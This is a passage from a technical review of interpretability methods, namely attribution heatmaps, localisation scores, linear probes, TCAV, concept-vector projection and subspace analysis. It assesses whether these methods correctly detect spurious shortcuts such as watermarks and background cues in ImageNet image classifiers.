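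To apply SpuFix to another network, the team finds the direction in that network's products that varies most closely with α_graffiti over the training photographs of freight cars, and removes its positive part. SpuFix raised the mean AUC most in the network where the team found the cues, and lowered that network's accuracy by 0.6 points. In the other networks, accuracy changed very little, but most of the AUC gains were also small. The small gains could mean that these networks rely less on the cues to begin with, or that a single matched direction captures only part of their reliance, and the mean AUC is not enough to tell which.

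There is a second risk of circularity here, besides the one discussed in "When a classifier's reliance on a shortcut counts as known", because the team chose the test photographs using the same values of α that SpuFix cuts off. They therefore collected ten new photographs for each of three classes without using any network to select them. On these, SpuFix reduced wrong answers from 6 to 3 for "hummingbird", from 8 to 4 for "gondola" (where the cue is houses along a canal) and from 7 to 0 for "flagpole". The sample is small, but the average probability of the wrong class also fell sharply, from 0.70 to 0.05 for "flagpole".

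Like the two ResNet-50s in the watermark experiments, the networks before and after SpuFix have the same activations but rely on the cue to different degrees. A method meant to measure how much a network uses graffiti should report less use after the correction.

### Do the older catalogue's cues matter?

Neuhaus and colleagues doubt that the entries in Salient ImageNet are harmful. They point out that its makers added noise to spurious regions and to core regions and saw no significant difference in classification performance. This could mean that noise on the spurious regions had very little effect, in which case the catalogue would list features that networks mostly ignore.

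Singla and Feizi found that adding noise to core regions (the objects themselves) and to spurious regions (the things that appear with them) lowered accuracy by similar amounts in all four networks they tested. The similar drops suggest that the networks relied on the spurious regions about as much as on the objects. Some single cues had large effects. Noise on the food lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on "plate" by 32 points, and noise on the flowers lowered its accuracy on "butterfly" by 22 points. For "drake", a male duck, noise on either of the two spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41 points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by less than 5.

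In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region did at least 20 points more damage than noise on some core region. This count is generous because it compares the most important spurious region with the least important core region. Noise on a duck's head, for example, may do little damage when the rest of the duck is visible.

Singla and colleagues themselves pointed out a more serious weakness. The regions come from heatmaps with soft edges, so a region labelled spurious can cover much of the object. Some of the effect attributed to the companion may therefore come from the object itself, and this could also be true of the fingers around a band-aid. The two averages also came from different sets of photographs.

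They corrected the comparison by using the same photographs for both measurements, enlarging the core region slightly, and treating everything outside it as spurious. A ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch was 74.4 percent accurate without noise, 52.0 percent with noise outside the core region, and 12.1 percent with noise on it. On average, then, the object matters far more than its surroundings, though the surroundings still matter a good deal. The earlier finding of no difference was at least partly due to how the regions were drawn. However, the corrected measure no longer tests the 630 listed cues, because the area outside the core region includes the sky and the lawn as well as the flowers.

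The ranking of networks also depends on the measure. In tests with noise, CLIP transformers not trained on ImageNet's labels appeared to rely on spurious features more than any other group. But when Wang and colleagues measured accuracy gaps, CLIP networks without this training did unusually well on photographs that lack the cue. Wang and colleagues, who include all three researchers who made the repaired comparison, now advise against using noise to compare different kinds of network, partly because some networks are trained on noisy images.

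Much of the dispute is over whether to ask if a model relies on a cue or if the cue alone can produce the wrong label. Singla and Feizi's experiments are evidence that models rely on particular cues, with the reservation about overlapping regions. They don't test whether a model would label food with no plate as "plate", which is what Neuhaus and colleagues mean by harm. The objection is fair on that question, although the results for the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet partly answer it.

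A known-answer test requires only that the network rely on the cue, so the stricter criterion excludes many usable cases. Meeting that criterion is also not quite enough to establish reliance. The 179 photographs show that networks classify some scenes with graffiti as "freight car", but those scenes also contain walls, metal panels and long horizontal edges. Nobody in these studies added graffiti to a photograph of a plain wall, or removed it from a photograph of a real freight car, and recorded the change in the score. Both edits are easy, and a scrambled version of the same graffiti would serve as a control. They would be worth making before marking any method right or wrong on this cue, including the attempts to recover such cues described in "Sparse autoencoders and circuits".

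### Matches and pucks

Some objects are very hard to separate from the things they appear with. Singla and colleagues give the example of "matchstick", where the flame counts as spurious because it is not part of the stick. But the flame's glare can hide the stick completely, and then the flame is the best evidence in the picture. Editing the image doesn't help much, because the flame also lights the fingers and the background, which would have to change too. "Lighter" has the same spurious cue, a flame in the dark, so a network can't choose between the two labels from a flame alone. It would be cleaner to photograph a match and a lighter in the same hand, each lit and unlit, and compare the network's scores for the two labels across the four pictures.

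Neuhaus and colleagues report an AUC of 0.69 for the class "puck", and the network gave that label to all 75 photographs of ice hockey in which no puck was visible. They conclude that the network has never learned what a puck is. The result shows that players and a rink are enough for the label, but the network could also be responding to the puck when one is visible.

With the outlines in Hard ImageNet, researchers can paint out the puck in a photograph of a game and check whether the classifier's score for "puck" changes. A close-up of a puck on a table would test whether the puck raises the score without the game around it. If the puck doesn't affect the score in either experiment, a heatmap that highlights it would be wrong, although most people would take it for a correct explanation.

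## Attribution maps: does the heatmap fall on the shortcut?

Both the network and the formula used to compute a heatmap affect whether it highlights the puck in a photograph of ice hockey. The common formulas define a pixel's contribution differently, so they can give different maps for the same network and photograph.

### How the main methods compute a map

Write f for the network's score for one class and xᵢ for the value of pixel i. (A colour pixel has three values, and researchers usually add up their attributions.)

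The *input gradient* is the simplest attribution:

attributionᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The gradient at pixel i measures how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. It covers only small changes, so if fading the watermark a little doesn't change the score, the gradient there is near zero, even if deleting the watermark would change the label.

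*Integrated gradients* avoids this by following the score all the way from a baseline image x′, often a plain black or grey one, to the photograph x:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x).

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, but the map depends on how the network behaves on the images along the line, most of which look like no real photograph. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, demonstrated this with a function of two variables. When they moved a bump in the function across the line, the attribution changed substantially, even though the bump was far from the point they were explaining. The formula's first factor is also zero for any pixel that already has the baseline's value, so with a black baseline, black lettering gets no attribution however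 much the network relies on it.

*Grad-CAM* works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. In a ResNet-50, each of the 2,048 filters in that layer produces a 7-by-7 grid of activations, Aₖ. Grad-CAM gives each filter one weight and adds up the grids:

αₖ = average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over the 49 cells

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₂₀₄₈A₂₀₄₈).

Grad-CAM then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map cannot separate thin lettering from the cardboard behind it.

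*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time. Suppose unit k has relevance Rₖ to pass on. A unit j in the layer below, with activation hⱼ and weight wⱼₖ, receives a share in proportion to what it fed into k:

Rⱼ = sum over k of (hⱼwⱼₖ / sum over all j′ of hⱼ′wⱼ′ₖ) × Rₖ.

The variant LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and LRP-αβ handles positive and negative contributions separately.

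*Occlusion* covers a region S and takes the drop in score, f(x) − f(x with S covered), as that region's attribution.

Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a network's "carton" score is c + w, capped at 1, where c is 1 if cardboard is visible and w is 1 if a watermark is visible. In a photograph that shows both, the input gradient is zero for both cues because the score is at its cap. Occlusion also gives zero for both, because hiding one cue leaves the other to keep the score at 1. Integrated gradients, starting from an image with neither cue, gives each 0.5. The network does use the watermark, since the score depends on it alone when the cardboard is hidden. But two of the three methods would not highlight it in this photograph.

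### The localisation score and the control model

To mark a map against a known shortcut, researchers need a number. A natural choice is the *localisation score*:

localisation score = (positive attribution inside the cue's region) / (positive attribution in the whole image).

The share of attribution that falls on a shortcut is hard to interpret on its own. In an invented example, a watermark covers 8 percent of an image and receives 20 percent of the positive attribution, two and a half times its share of the area. But the watermark also receives 18 percent in a map of the same image for a control model, which earlier experiments have shown to ignore watermarks. Most of the 20 percent therefore had nothing to do with reliance on the watermark, and a person given both maps could hardly tell which model uses it.

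Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found much the same thing in real networks. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of 9,600 photographs. In the *confounded* version, a translucent watermark was on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats. In the *balanced* version, it was on half of each, and the third version had no watermarks. Networks trained on the confounded version had an AUC of 0.92 on test images watermarked in the same proportions, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced version had an AUC of 0.89 on both test sets. The confounded networks therefore relied on the watermark, while the balanced ones hardly did.

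The team then computed maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two kinds of LRP. They divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image, ignoring signs. This ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, whether the network had learned from the confounded or the balanced training set. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the choice of training set explained 2 or 3 percent. Networks trained on the confounded set did place slightly more attribution on the watermark, as expected, but the difference was far too small to tell from a single map which set the network had learned from. An edge detector, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

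A second experiment suggests that some of the attribution comes from the watermark's high pixel values. The team retrained the networks on the same pictures with the colour scale reversed, so that bright pixels had low values. Accuracy was about the same, but two methods, LRP-ε and a relative of integrated gradients called Gradient SHAP, now gave the watermark's area *less* attribution when the watermark was there than when it was not. This is probably because integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and LRP multiplies by the pixel's value in its last step. Both multiplications would raise a bright watermark's attribution under the usual colour scale and lower it under the reversed one.

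Some of the attribution to the watermark was justified, however. The networks trained without watermarks gave it the most attribution, but their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had one, so the mark did affect their output a little and a correct map should show that. Clark and colleagues also point out that a balanced network may need to process the watermark to discount it and detect what lies underneath. Even if that justifies the attribution in the balanced networks, the maps still fail as a test for shortcuts, because they look nearly the same whether a network relies on the watermark or discounts it.

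The cats-and-dogs study used the same LRP settings with which Lapuschkin and colleagues had found the source tag on horse pictures. The earlier finding still holds, because they confirmed it by editing the photographs. Their heatmaps also differed between a classifier that used the tag and one that did not, which salience alone cannot explain. However, those two classifiers were of very different types, while the ones in the cats-and-dogs study differed only in their training images and random starting points. The Grad-CAM maps on RIVAL10 barely differed between networks, which is consistent with the more pessimistic view.

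In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) make the control model part of the method. They divide each image into regions, rank the regions by average attribution, and take each region's median rank over the test set. They do this for three networks: the one under test, a control trained on balanced data, and a network trained to predict the suspected cue. If the tested network's ranking resembles the cue predictor's more than the control's ranking can account for, that is evidence of a shortcut. They report that, on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces, the measure responds to how strongly the cue and label were correlated in training.

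Those images are roughly aligned, so a given region shows about the same thing in each. Most ImageNet photographs aren't, so a fixed grid would blur a cue whose position varies. The method might suit the carton watermark, which is always in the middle, but someone would still have to suspect watermarks in advance to train the cue predictor.

### Networks that must use the cue

A control model shows how much attribution a map gives to a cue that the network ignores. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) built the opposite case, in which the network can use hardly anything except the cue.

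Planting a cue that always accompanies the label does not guarantee that a network uses it. Zhou and colleagues checked an earlier test in which dogs and birds each had their own kind of background, and found that a network could classify the images accurately from the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so nobody could say what a correct map should look like. To make the original evidence unreliable, they collected photographs of similar bird species from Flickr, kept each label with probability r, and swapped it otherwise. At r = 0.5, the bird gives no information about the label. They then altered part of every photograph that ended up with the first label, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A network that ignores the alteration will be right about half the time, so one that is right 95 percent of the time must be using it, and nearly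 all the attribution should lie in the altered region.

Of 100 networks, 70 passed 95 percent accuracy. The team tested five methods on them: input gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. The last two hide parts of the image in many combinations and estimate each part's contribution from the results. None of the five consistently put nearly all the attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 percent there when the region covered 40 percent of the image. Spreading attribution evenly would have put 40 percent there, so SHAP got about halfway from that baseline to 100 percent.

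Half of the test photographs were unaltered, and for those the network's evidence was that the watermark was missing. A correct map should then highlight the place where it would have been. The methods often did worse at this than at finding a watermark that was present. The same problem could arise on ImageNet when a ResNet-50 labels a plain carton "modem" partly because the watermark is missing, since the photograph contains no watermark for a heatmap to highlight.

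Zhou and colleagues also made the birds informative again by raising r in steps from 0.5 to 1. The region's fair share of the credit is then less obvious, so they set a minimum using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. With r = 0.8 and a network that is always right, accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1 if the altered region is available first, a gain of 0.5. If the bird is available first, accuracy can reach at most 0.8, so adding the region gains at least 0.2. The average gain from the region is therefore at least 0.35, which is 70 percent of the total gain of 0.5. In general, the region deserves at least 1.5 − r of the credit.

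In 120 networks, SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as r rose, as it should. Input gradients stayed in the permitted range only on photographs that had the watermark. None of this worked for the other alterations, even with SHAP. SHAP also gave more attribution to more visible watermarks, although every network depended completely on its watermark. This makes SHAP less promising for finding shortcuts that people have overlooked, which tend to be faint.

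A network might recognise a brightened patch by comparing it with its surroundings, in which case some attribution outside the patch would be correct. This is less of a concern for watermarks, where the strokes themselves are the evidence. As with any strong planted cue, failing to highlight it is stronger evidence against a method than highlighting it is in the method's favour.

### Raising the dose

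If a map measures reliance on a shortcut, it should change as that reliance grows. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, tested this with ImageNet's zebras and horses. They put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs, varied the proportion with watermarks, and trained a small convolutional network on each version.

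They then computed LRP maps for test images that all had the watermark. A segmentation program outlined up to twelve named parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", and the researchers ranked the parts by average attribution per pixel. The watermark stood out clearly once about 15 percent of the zebras in training had one. Accuracy gave little sign of a shortcut until the proportion passed 25 percent. At the highest proportion, the network used only the watermark, labelling every image that had one "zebra" and every other image "horse".

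Hinns and Martens conclude that the maps can reveal a shortcut that does not show up in accuracy. This is plausible, since the watermark could raise the "zebra" score without changing any predicted labels. But they did not report how the score changed when they added the watermark, so there is no independent confirmation that the network with 15 percent relied on it. The maps were also a poor measure of how much a network relied on the watermark. Beyond 25 percent, the accuracy difference between clean and watermarked images grew from 3.6 to 50 points, while the watermark's average rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. A rank cannot go above first place, so it had to level off as reliance on the watermark grew.

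This result is hard to reconcile with the cats-and-dogs results, where training made little difference to the maps and the networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most attribution. One possible reason is that the two studies handled signs differently. Clark and colleagues dropped the sign of each pixel's attribution before averaging. Hinns and Martens averaged first and dropped the sign afterwards, so positive and negative values within the watermark could cancel out. A network that merely reacts to sharp edges may give the watermark a mixture of positive and negative attributions that average to a small value, while a network that uses the watermark as evidence for "zebra" would give it mostly positive ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but recomputing the cats-and-dogs scores with the signs left in would be enough.

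In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a block of colour to between 0 and 100 percent of the training images in datasets of faces and everyday scenes. The block had a fixed position and a different colour for each class. Their own attribution method, a form of occlusion, uses a network trained on captioned images to find the patches that match a phrase such as "smiling", hides them, and records the drop in the class's probability. They tested whether the average attribution to real concepts, such as smiling, fell as the networks came to depend on the block, but did not check whether any map highlighted the block itself.

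It did for their method, with correlations of 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on scenes. TCAV, a method based on concept vectors, had 0.27 and −0.42. The exact values need some caution, because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether the correlation is with accuracy on clean images or with the accuracy gap, and whether it covers 4 or 11 proportions. Hiding something and measuring the drop is close to the definition of reliance, so a method that does this ought to do well here. But a method could pass this test without locating the shortcut. It would show only that the network had stopped using smiles, and a person would still have to find the block.

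### Removing one patch at a time

Vision transformers allow a cleaner form of occlusion. The network takes a row of patches of any length, so a researcher can leave one out instead of painting it grey. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* applies this to ImageNet's validation images. The influence of patch k is

Δₖ = (probability of the correct class) − (probability of the correct class without patch k).

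The study then compares patches inside and outside the box that ImageNet's annotators drew around the object:

A-TSI = (average Δ outside the box) / (average Δ inside the box)

M-TSI = (largest Δ outside the box) / (largest Δ inside the box).

TSI stands for "token spuriosity index", and a value above 1 means that the patches outside the box have more influence than those inside it. The study tests three ViT-B/16 networks. One was trained on labels in the usual way, while the other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained without labels. The analysis leaves out 11,221 images in which the box covers nearly everything. On the 26,317 remaining images that all three networks classify correctly, the mean M-TSI is 0.64 for the ordinary network, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE.

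The same three classes come out on top for every network:

| Mean M-TSI, correctly classified images | Ordinary training | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| space bar | 4.99 | 3.69 | 2.56 |
| puck | 3.84 | 3.26 | 3.09 |
| ping-pong ball | 3.35 | 4.83 | 3.18 |

Each Δ is the measured effect of a change to the network's input. The main text reports no separate experiment to confirm the reliance it flags, such as pasting a flagged watermark onto other images. Two of the classes, "space bar" and "puck", are also in Hard ImageNet, where other networks usually kept the label after researchers had removed the object. These transformers therefore probably rely on the surroundings too, though the Hard ImageNet result does not confirm which patches matter.

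M-TSI also tends to be higher for small objects simply because they fill fewer patches. A puck may fill one or two, which leaves almost 195 outside the box, and the largest of 195 numbers tends to exceed the largest of two even if influence is scattered at random. M-TSI and A-TSI disagree about small objects. In the ordinary network, the mean M-TSI is 0.88 for objects with boxes of up to 40 patches and 0.51 for those with boxes of 121 to 160, which suggests that the network depends more on the surroundings when the object is small. The mean A-TSI is 0.37 for the small objects and 0.64 for the large ones, which suggests the reverse.

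A-TSI compares average influence per patch, so it doesn't show how much influence the patches outside the box have in total. With a box of 20 patches and an A-TSI of 0.37, the 176 patches outside have more than three times the combined influence of those inside. A localisation score would show this because it sums attribution instead of averaging it.

Some of the flagged classes probably don't involve shortcuts. "Rapeseed" is in the top ten for all three networks, but the boxes sometimes cover only a few plants in a whole field, so the influential patches outside the box may also show rapeseed. The study acknowledges this and calls the indices a proxy. Removing one patch at a time can also miss a shortcut. A watermark that runs across many patches is still legible when one of them is removed, much as in the invented network where either cue was enough.

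Photographs whose most influential patches lie on a watermark would be good candidates for a known-answer test, once someone had removed the whole watermark and recorded the change in score.

### Should attribution fall on the object?

The token study treats influence outside the object as a fault in the network, but Murphy and Shrestha use nearly the same quantity to judge attribution methods. One of their measures is Relevance Mass Accuracy, the share of positive attribution that falls inside an outline of the object, and they count a higher share as better. This is a localisation score with the object as the region. If a map highlights the snow around a pair of skis, the token study would count this as a fault in the network, whereas Murphy and Shrestha would give the attribution method a lower score.

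Choosing attribution methods by Relevance Mass Accuracy, the share of attribution that falls on the labelled object, would favour methods that hide shortcuts. Suppose that careful edits to a photograph show a network drawing three quarters of its "space bar" score from the neighbouring keys (an invented figure). A map that correctly reflects this scores 0.25, while a map that wrongly puts everything on the space bar scores 1, the maximum. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) notes that high attribution on an irrelevant area can come from a poor attribution method or from a flawed model, and that the map alone is not enough to tell which.

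Murphy and Shrestha describe the measure as a test of spatial alignment and report it separately from tests of faithfulness, which change pixels and measure the effect on the score. Their results for a ResNet-50 show why the separation matters. SmoothGrad puts 57 percent of its positive attribution on the object, and integrated gradients puts 52 percent. But when the researchers removed random sets of pixels and checked whether the attributions predicted the change in score, the correlation was about zero for SmoothGrad and only 0.02 for integrated gradients. SmoothGrad did better on another test that ignored signs, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the test.

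Object outlines can still be useful if one first measures what the network relies on. If removing the background from a photograph leaves the network's score unchanged and removing the object sharply lowers it, attribution should fall on the object. If swapping the background changes the score a lot, some attribution should fall outside the object. An average over all of ImageNet mixes the two kinds of photograph, so the best possible share of attribution inside the outlines is an unknown number below 1.

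### The test that seems to be missing

ImageNet-W would avoid much of this trouble because the watermark's position is known and its effects have been measured. A brief search found no study that scores attribution maps on ImageNet-W or Spurious ImageNet. The closest match was a short remark by Li and colleagues about heatmaps for the ResNet-50.

A proper version would take little work. A researcher could compare the two versions of the frozen ResNet-50 with alternative last layers, since the first relies on the watermark much more than the second. They could paste the Chinese characters into a corner of several hundred plain carton photographs, away from the carton, and confirm that both networks still respond as expected. They could then compute each network's localisation score and repeat the test with Arabic letters and with a blank translucent band. If a method mainly highlights whatever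 is visually salient, the scores will be about the same for both networks, and the Arabic letters will attract nearly as much attribution as the Chinese ones. If it highlights what the network relies on, the first network should have the higher score, and only for the Chinese characters.

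## Probes, concept vectors and single filters: is the shortcut encoded, and is it used?

A heatmap can show that a network relies on the middle of a carton photograph, but not whether it relies on the Chinese characters there or the cardboard behind them. The network's activations may show which, because characters and cardboard can affect them differently even when they occupy the same pixels. But a researcher who finds that the activations encode the characters still has to check whether the network uses that information.

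### Training a probe

To train a probe for the watermark, a researcher collects photographs with it and photographs without it, runs them all through the network, and records the activations at one layer. Write a for the activations of one photograph. The researcher then trains a linear classifier on these records while leaving the network itself unchanged. The classifier learns a vector v and a constant b, and labels a photograph "watermarked" when

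v · a + b > 0.

The concept activation vector (CAV) is v scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the probe's boundary between the two sets.

The probe's accuracy means little unless it is measured on photographs that were not used to train it. With 60 training photographs and several thousand activations, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two sets, including two random ones. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CAVs, measured accuracy on held-out photographs at each layer of a network. The linear classifiers identified colours well throughout the network, and identified objects and people better in later layers.

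### Why detecting a cue does not show that the network uses it

A probe with 99 percent accuracy shows that the activations differ when the watermark is present. Whether the difference affects the class score depends on the layers above. The simplest case is the layer just before the end of a ResNet-50, where the score for "carton" is w · a plus a constant. If the watermark moves the activations by t along v, the score changes by

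t × (w · v).

Suppose the watermark moves the activations by 4 units along v. The "carton" score then rises by 8 points in a network where w · v is 2 but doesn't change in one where w · v is 0, even though the probe is equally accurate on both.

So the researcher needs a second step, commonly ablation or the directional derivative. Ablation along the direction means removing the component of the activations along v and measuring how the class score changes. The directional derivative measures how fast the score changes when the activations move slightly along v.

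### TCAV

Kim and colleagues built their method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), on the directional derivative. Write hₖ(a) for the score of class k as a function of the activations at the chosen layer. For a photograph x,

S(x) = ∇hₖ(a) · v

TCAV score = share of the class-k photographs for which S(x) > 0.

If a small step along the watermark direction raises the "carton" score in 90 of 100 carton photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

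Any two sets of photographs, even random ones, produce a CAV, so the method includes a significance test. The researcher trains the CAV many times, typically 500, with different random photographs as counterexamples, and checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this test rejected a "dotted" direction that had scored highly for "zebra" at one layer. The test guards against unlucky counterexamples but not a flaw in the concept photographs. If every watermarked photograph also has a white background, the background could influence the CAV in all 500 runs.

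The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs with a positive sensitivity, however small. A direction that adds only a thousandth of a point to the carton score of every carton photograph therefore gets a TCAV score of 1. This would matter when comparing Li and colleagues' two versions of the frozen ResNet-50, which rely on the watermark to different degrees. At the second-to-last layer, ∇hₖ(a) is w, which is the same for every photograph. S(x) therefore always has the same sign, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, and it would probably be 1 for both networks. A researcher could distinguish them by the value of w · v, and Kim and colleagues note that the size of the sensitivities can be used instead of the sign.

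Like the input gradient, the directional derivative can also miss a cue when the score has already levelled off.

### The caption experiment

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. They trained four networks, each on a set with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. In one set, every caption named the object. They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had learned to recognise the object itself.

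For cabs, accuracy on images without captions and the TCAV score for the object were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the training captions became less reliable.

The team also showed 50 crowd workers heatmaps made for two of the networks with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The workers rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly picked the more important one 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

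This is a good result for TCAV, but the ground truth is only approximate. Accuracy without captions shows whether the network can classify from the object alone, but it is weaker evidence of whether the network uses a caption when there is one. A network could recognise every cab without a caption and still change its answer when the caption under a cab reads "zebra". Testing the networks on deliberately wrong captions would have measured that directly. The comparison with heatmaps also somewhat favours TCAV, because each worker judged from four photographs at a time, while a TCAV score summarises a whole class.

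### TCAV on ImageNet classes

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to two convolutional networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They found that several concepts that are not part of the labelled object were important to the networks' predictions: arms for "dumbbell", Siberian huskies for "dog sled", women for "apron", and people of one particular race for "ping-pong ball". Thirty pictures of each concept from an image search were enough for the "dumbbell" result.

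None of these counts as a known shortcut on this evidence. Researchers suspected arms because an earlier image, generated to strongly activate a "dumbbell" neuron, showed an arm holding the weight. TCAV also linked arms to dumbbells, but the study did not remove the arms from any photographs. The "dog sled" result fits the finding from *Hard ImageNet* that networks often still predict a label after the labelled object is removed. But those edits left both the dogs and the snow in place, so they can't show whether networks rely on the huskies in particular. Painting out the arms or the dogs and recording the class score would settle both cases.

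### Projecting the direction out

Anders and colleagues used ablation along the direction to suppress shortcuts. They insert one extra step after a chosen layer, which replaces the activations x with

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz,

where z is the average activation of photographs without the cue. The first term removes whatever part of x lies along v. The second puts back the amount that an average clean photograph has. In an invented example, clean photographs average 1 along v, and a photograph with the cue has 5. The step moves the 5 to 1. A clean photograph at 1.2 also moves to 1, so it hardly changes. The later layers can then learn nothing from v, because every photograph has the same value along it.

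The first test of the correction used digits with planted colours. The correction improved accuracy on coloured test digits but didn't fully restore it. Projecting out a random direction instead did severe damage, so the improvement depended on removing the right direction.

On ImageNet, the team applied the method to VGG-16 and to cues such as the mannequin heads that appear with stoles. (For the carton watermark, they had pasted the mark onto training images and retrained the network, so there is no comparable projection result for it.) Nobody can easily paste a mannequin head onto thousands of photographs, so they added the CAV to the activations instead. These are the average scores at one layer for images from 100 classes, divided by the largest score for each image:

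| Activations | Score for the correct class | Score for "stole" |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| CAV added | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| CAV added, then projected out | 0.87 | 0.11 |

On unchanged activations, the correction moved the average scores by no more than 0.03.

The second row is evidence that the network uses the direction, because adding it pushes photographs of other things towards "stole". The third row is much less informative. For any amount t,

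(I − vvᵀ)(x + tv) = (I − vvᵀ)x,

so the projection is bound to remove a vector that the experimenters added along v themselves. Anders and colleagues recognise this, and add that the numbers cannot show whether v really stands for mannequin heads. To check that, they computed LRP heatmaps for the probe and found that these mostly highlighted the intended cue. But LRP also highlighted watermarks in networks that hardly relied on them, as the cats-and-dogs study found. A better check would be to paint out the heads in real photographs of stoles and record the drop in the "stole" score with and without the projection. If v captures the heads, the drop should nearly vanish once the projection is in place.

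The small effect on unchanged activations is reassuring but not surprising, because few photographs from 100 assorted classes contain a mannequin head.

### What else the direction contains

The projection is valid only if everything else the network needs is orthogonal to v. This condition often fails, because a probe uses any feature that helps separate the two sets of photographs.

One of the ImageNet cues was the rounded corners of a set of stole pictures, which all show the same person wearing the same blue stole. At an early layer of VGG-16, projecting out the CAV for "rounded corners" reduced the LRP attribution on the corners, as intended. At a later layer, it mainly reduced the attribution on the stole, and the attribution on the corners increased. The corners and the stole always appear together in these pictures, so training on them alone could not determine which of the two the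 probe would represent.

Anders and colleagues found the same problem in a network that classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of "male". They trained the CAV on photographs of men with and without collars, but the direction also picked up uncovered ears, which tend to appear alongside collars. It worked less well on photographs of women. The probe responded to one woman's long hair as if it were a collar, and the correction sometimes increased the attribution on real collars.

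Simple arithmetic shows how the mixing happens. A rough way to estimate a CAV is to subtract the average activations of the photographs without the cue from the average of those with it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 90 percent of the watermarked photographs have a white background, against 30 percent of the others, and that each cue adds its own vector to the activations. Then

difference of averages = watermark vector + 0.6 × white-background vector.

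A network that used only white backgrounds would respond to this direction, and a researcher would wrongly report that the network used the watermark. A trained linear classifier gives the watermark and the background different weights, but including the background still helps it classify.

The direction also depends on the counterexamples. If the positive photographs are watermarked cartons and the counterexamples are random photographs, the direction will represent cartons as well as watermarks, so a high TCAV score for "carton" is to be expected. Taking both sets from the class "carton" avoids this, but the direction may then not work on photographs of other classes, as happened with the collars.

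For watermarks, both problems are simple to solve. A researcher can paste the characters onto photographs from many classes and train the probe on each photograph with and without them. The two versions share the same object and background, so they differ only in the watermark. Adding a plain translucent band to the unmarked version would also remove the effect of covering part of the picture. Mannequin heads and collars are harder, because someone has to edit them in or out convincingly.

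The best layer also varies with the cue. In VGG-16, Anders and colleagues got cleaner results at an earlier layer for borders and other fixed patterns, and at a later layer for mannequin heads and bare upper bodies. A fair test therefore needs a rule for choosing the layer in advance.

### Someone has to supply the concept

TCAV tests only the concepts that a researcher supplies, and in a known-answer test the researcher already knows the shortcut when choosing the concept photographs. TCAV is useful for confirming a suspicion, but a high score for the only concept supplied is weak evidence that the method could pick out the right cue from several.

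The test is harder when the method must rank several candidate concepts. The kinds of writing that Li and colleagues tried on the ResNet-50 would be good candidates, because their effects on real cartons are known. A good concept method should rank Chinese and Korean highest, then Japanese, with English and Arabic last. Ordinary TCAV scores may not produce this ranking, because related concepts have overlapping CAVs and the score ignores the size of the effect. For such cases, Kim and colleagues suggest *relative* CAVs, where the classifier learns to separate a concept from related ones, such as Chinese from Arabic characters, instead of from random photographs.

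### Dividing the score among subspaces

One can avoid choosing concept photographs by dividing up the class score itself. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* does this by splitting the activations at a middle layer into a few groups of directions, called subspaces. Each has a matrix Uₖ that picks out its part of the activations. Its share of the score is

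Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc),

where c records how strongly the score responds to each activation. An attribution method such as LRP supplies c, and the shares of all the subspaces add up to the total attribution at that layer.

When a subspace is a single direction v, the formula becomes

R = (v · a) × (v · c).

The first factor is how much of the cue is present, which a probe measures. If c is the gradient, the second factor is TCAV's S(x). The product is large only when the cue is in the photograph and affects the score. A cue that the network encodes but does not use therefore has a share of zero.

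Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) searches for subspaces that each contribute very heavily to the score for some photographs, while keeping their total contributions reasonably balanced. Unlike principal component analysis, it ignores directions along which the activations vary a lot without affecting the score.

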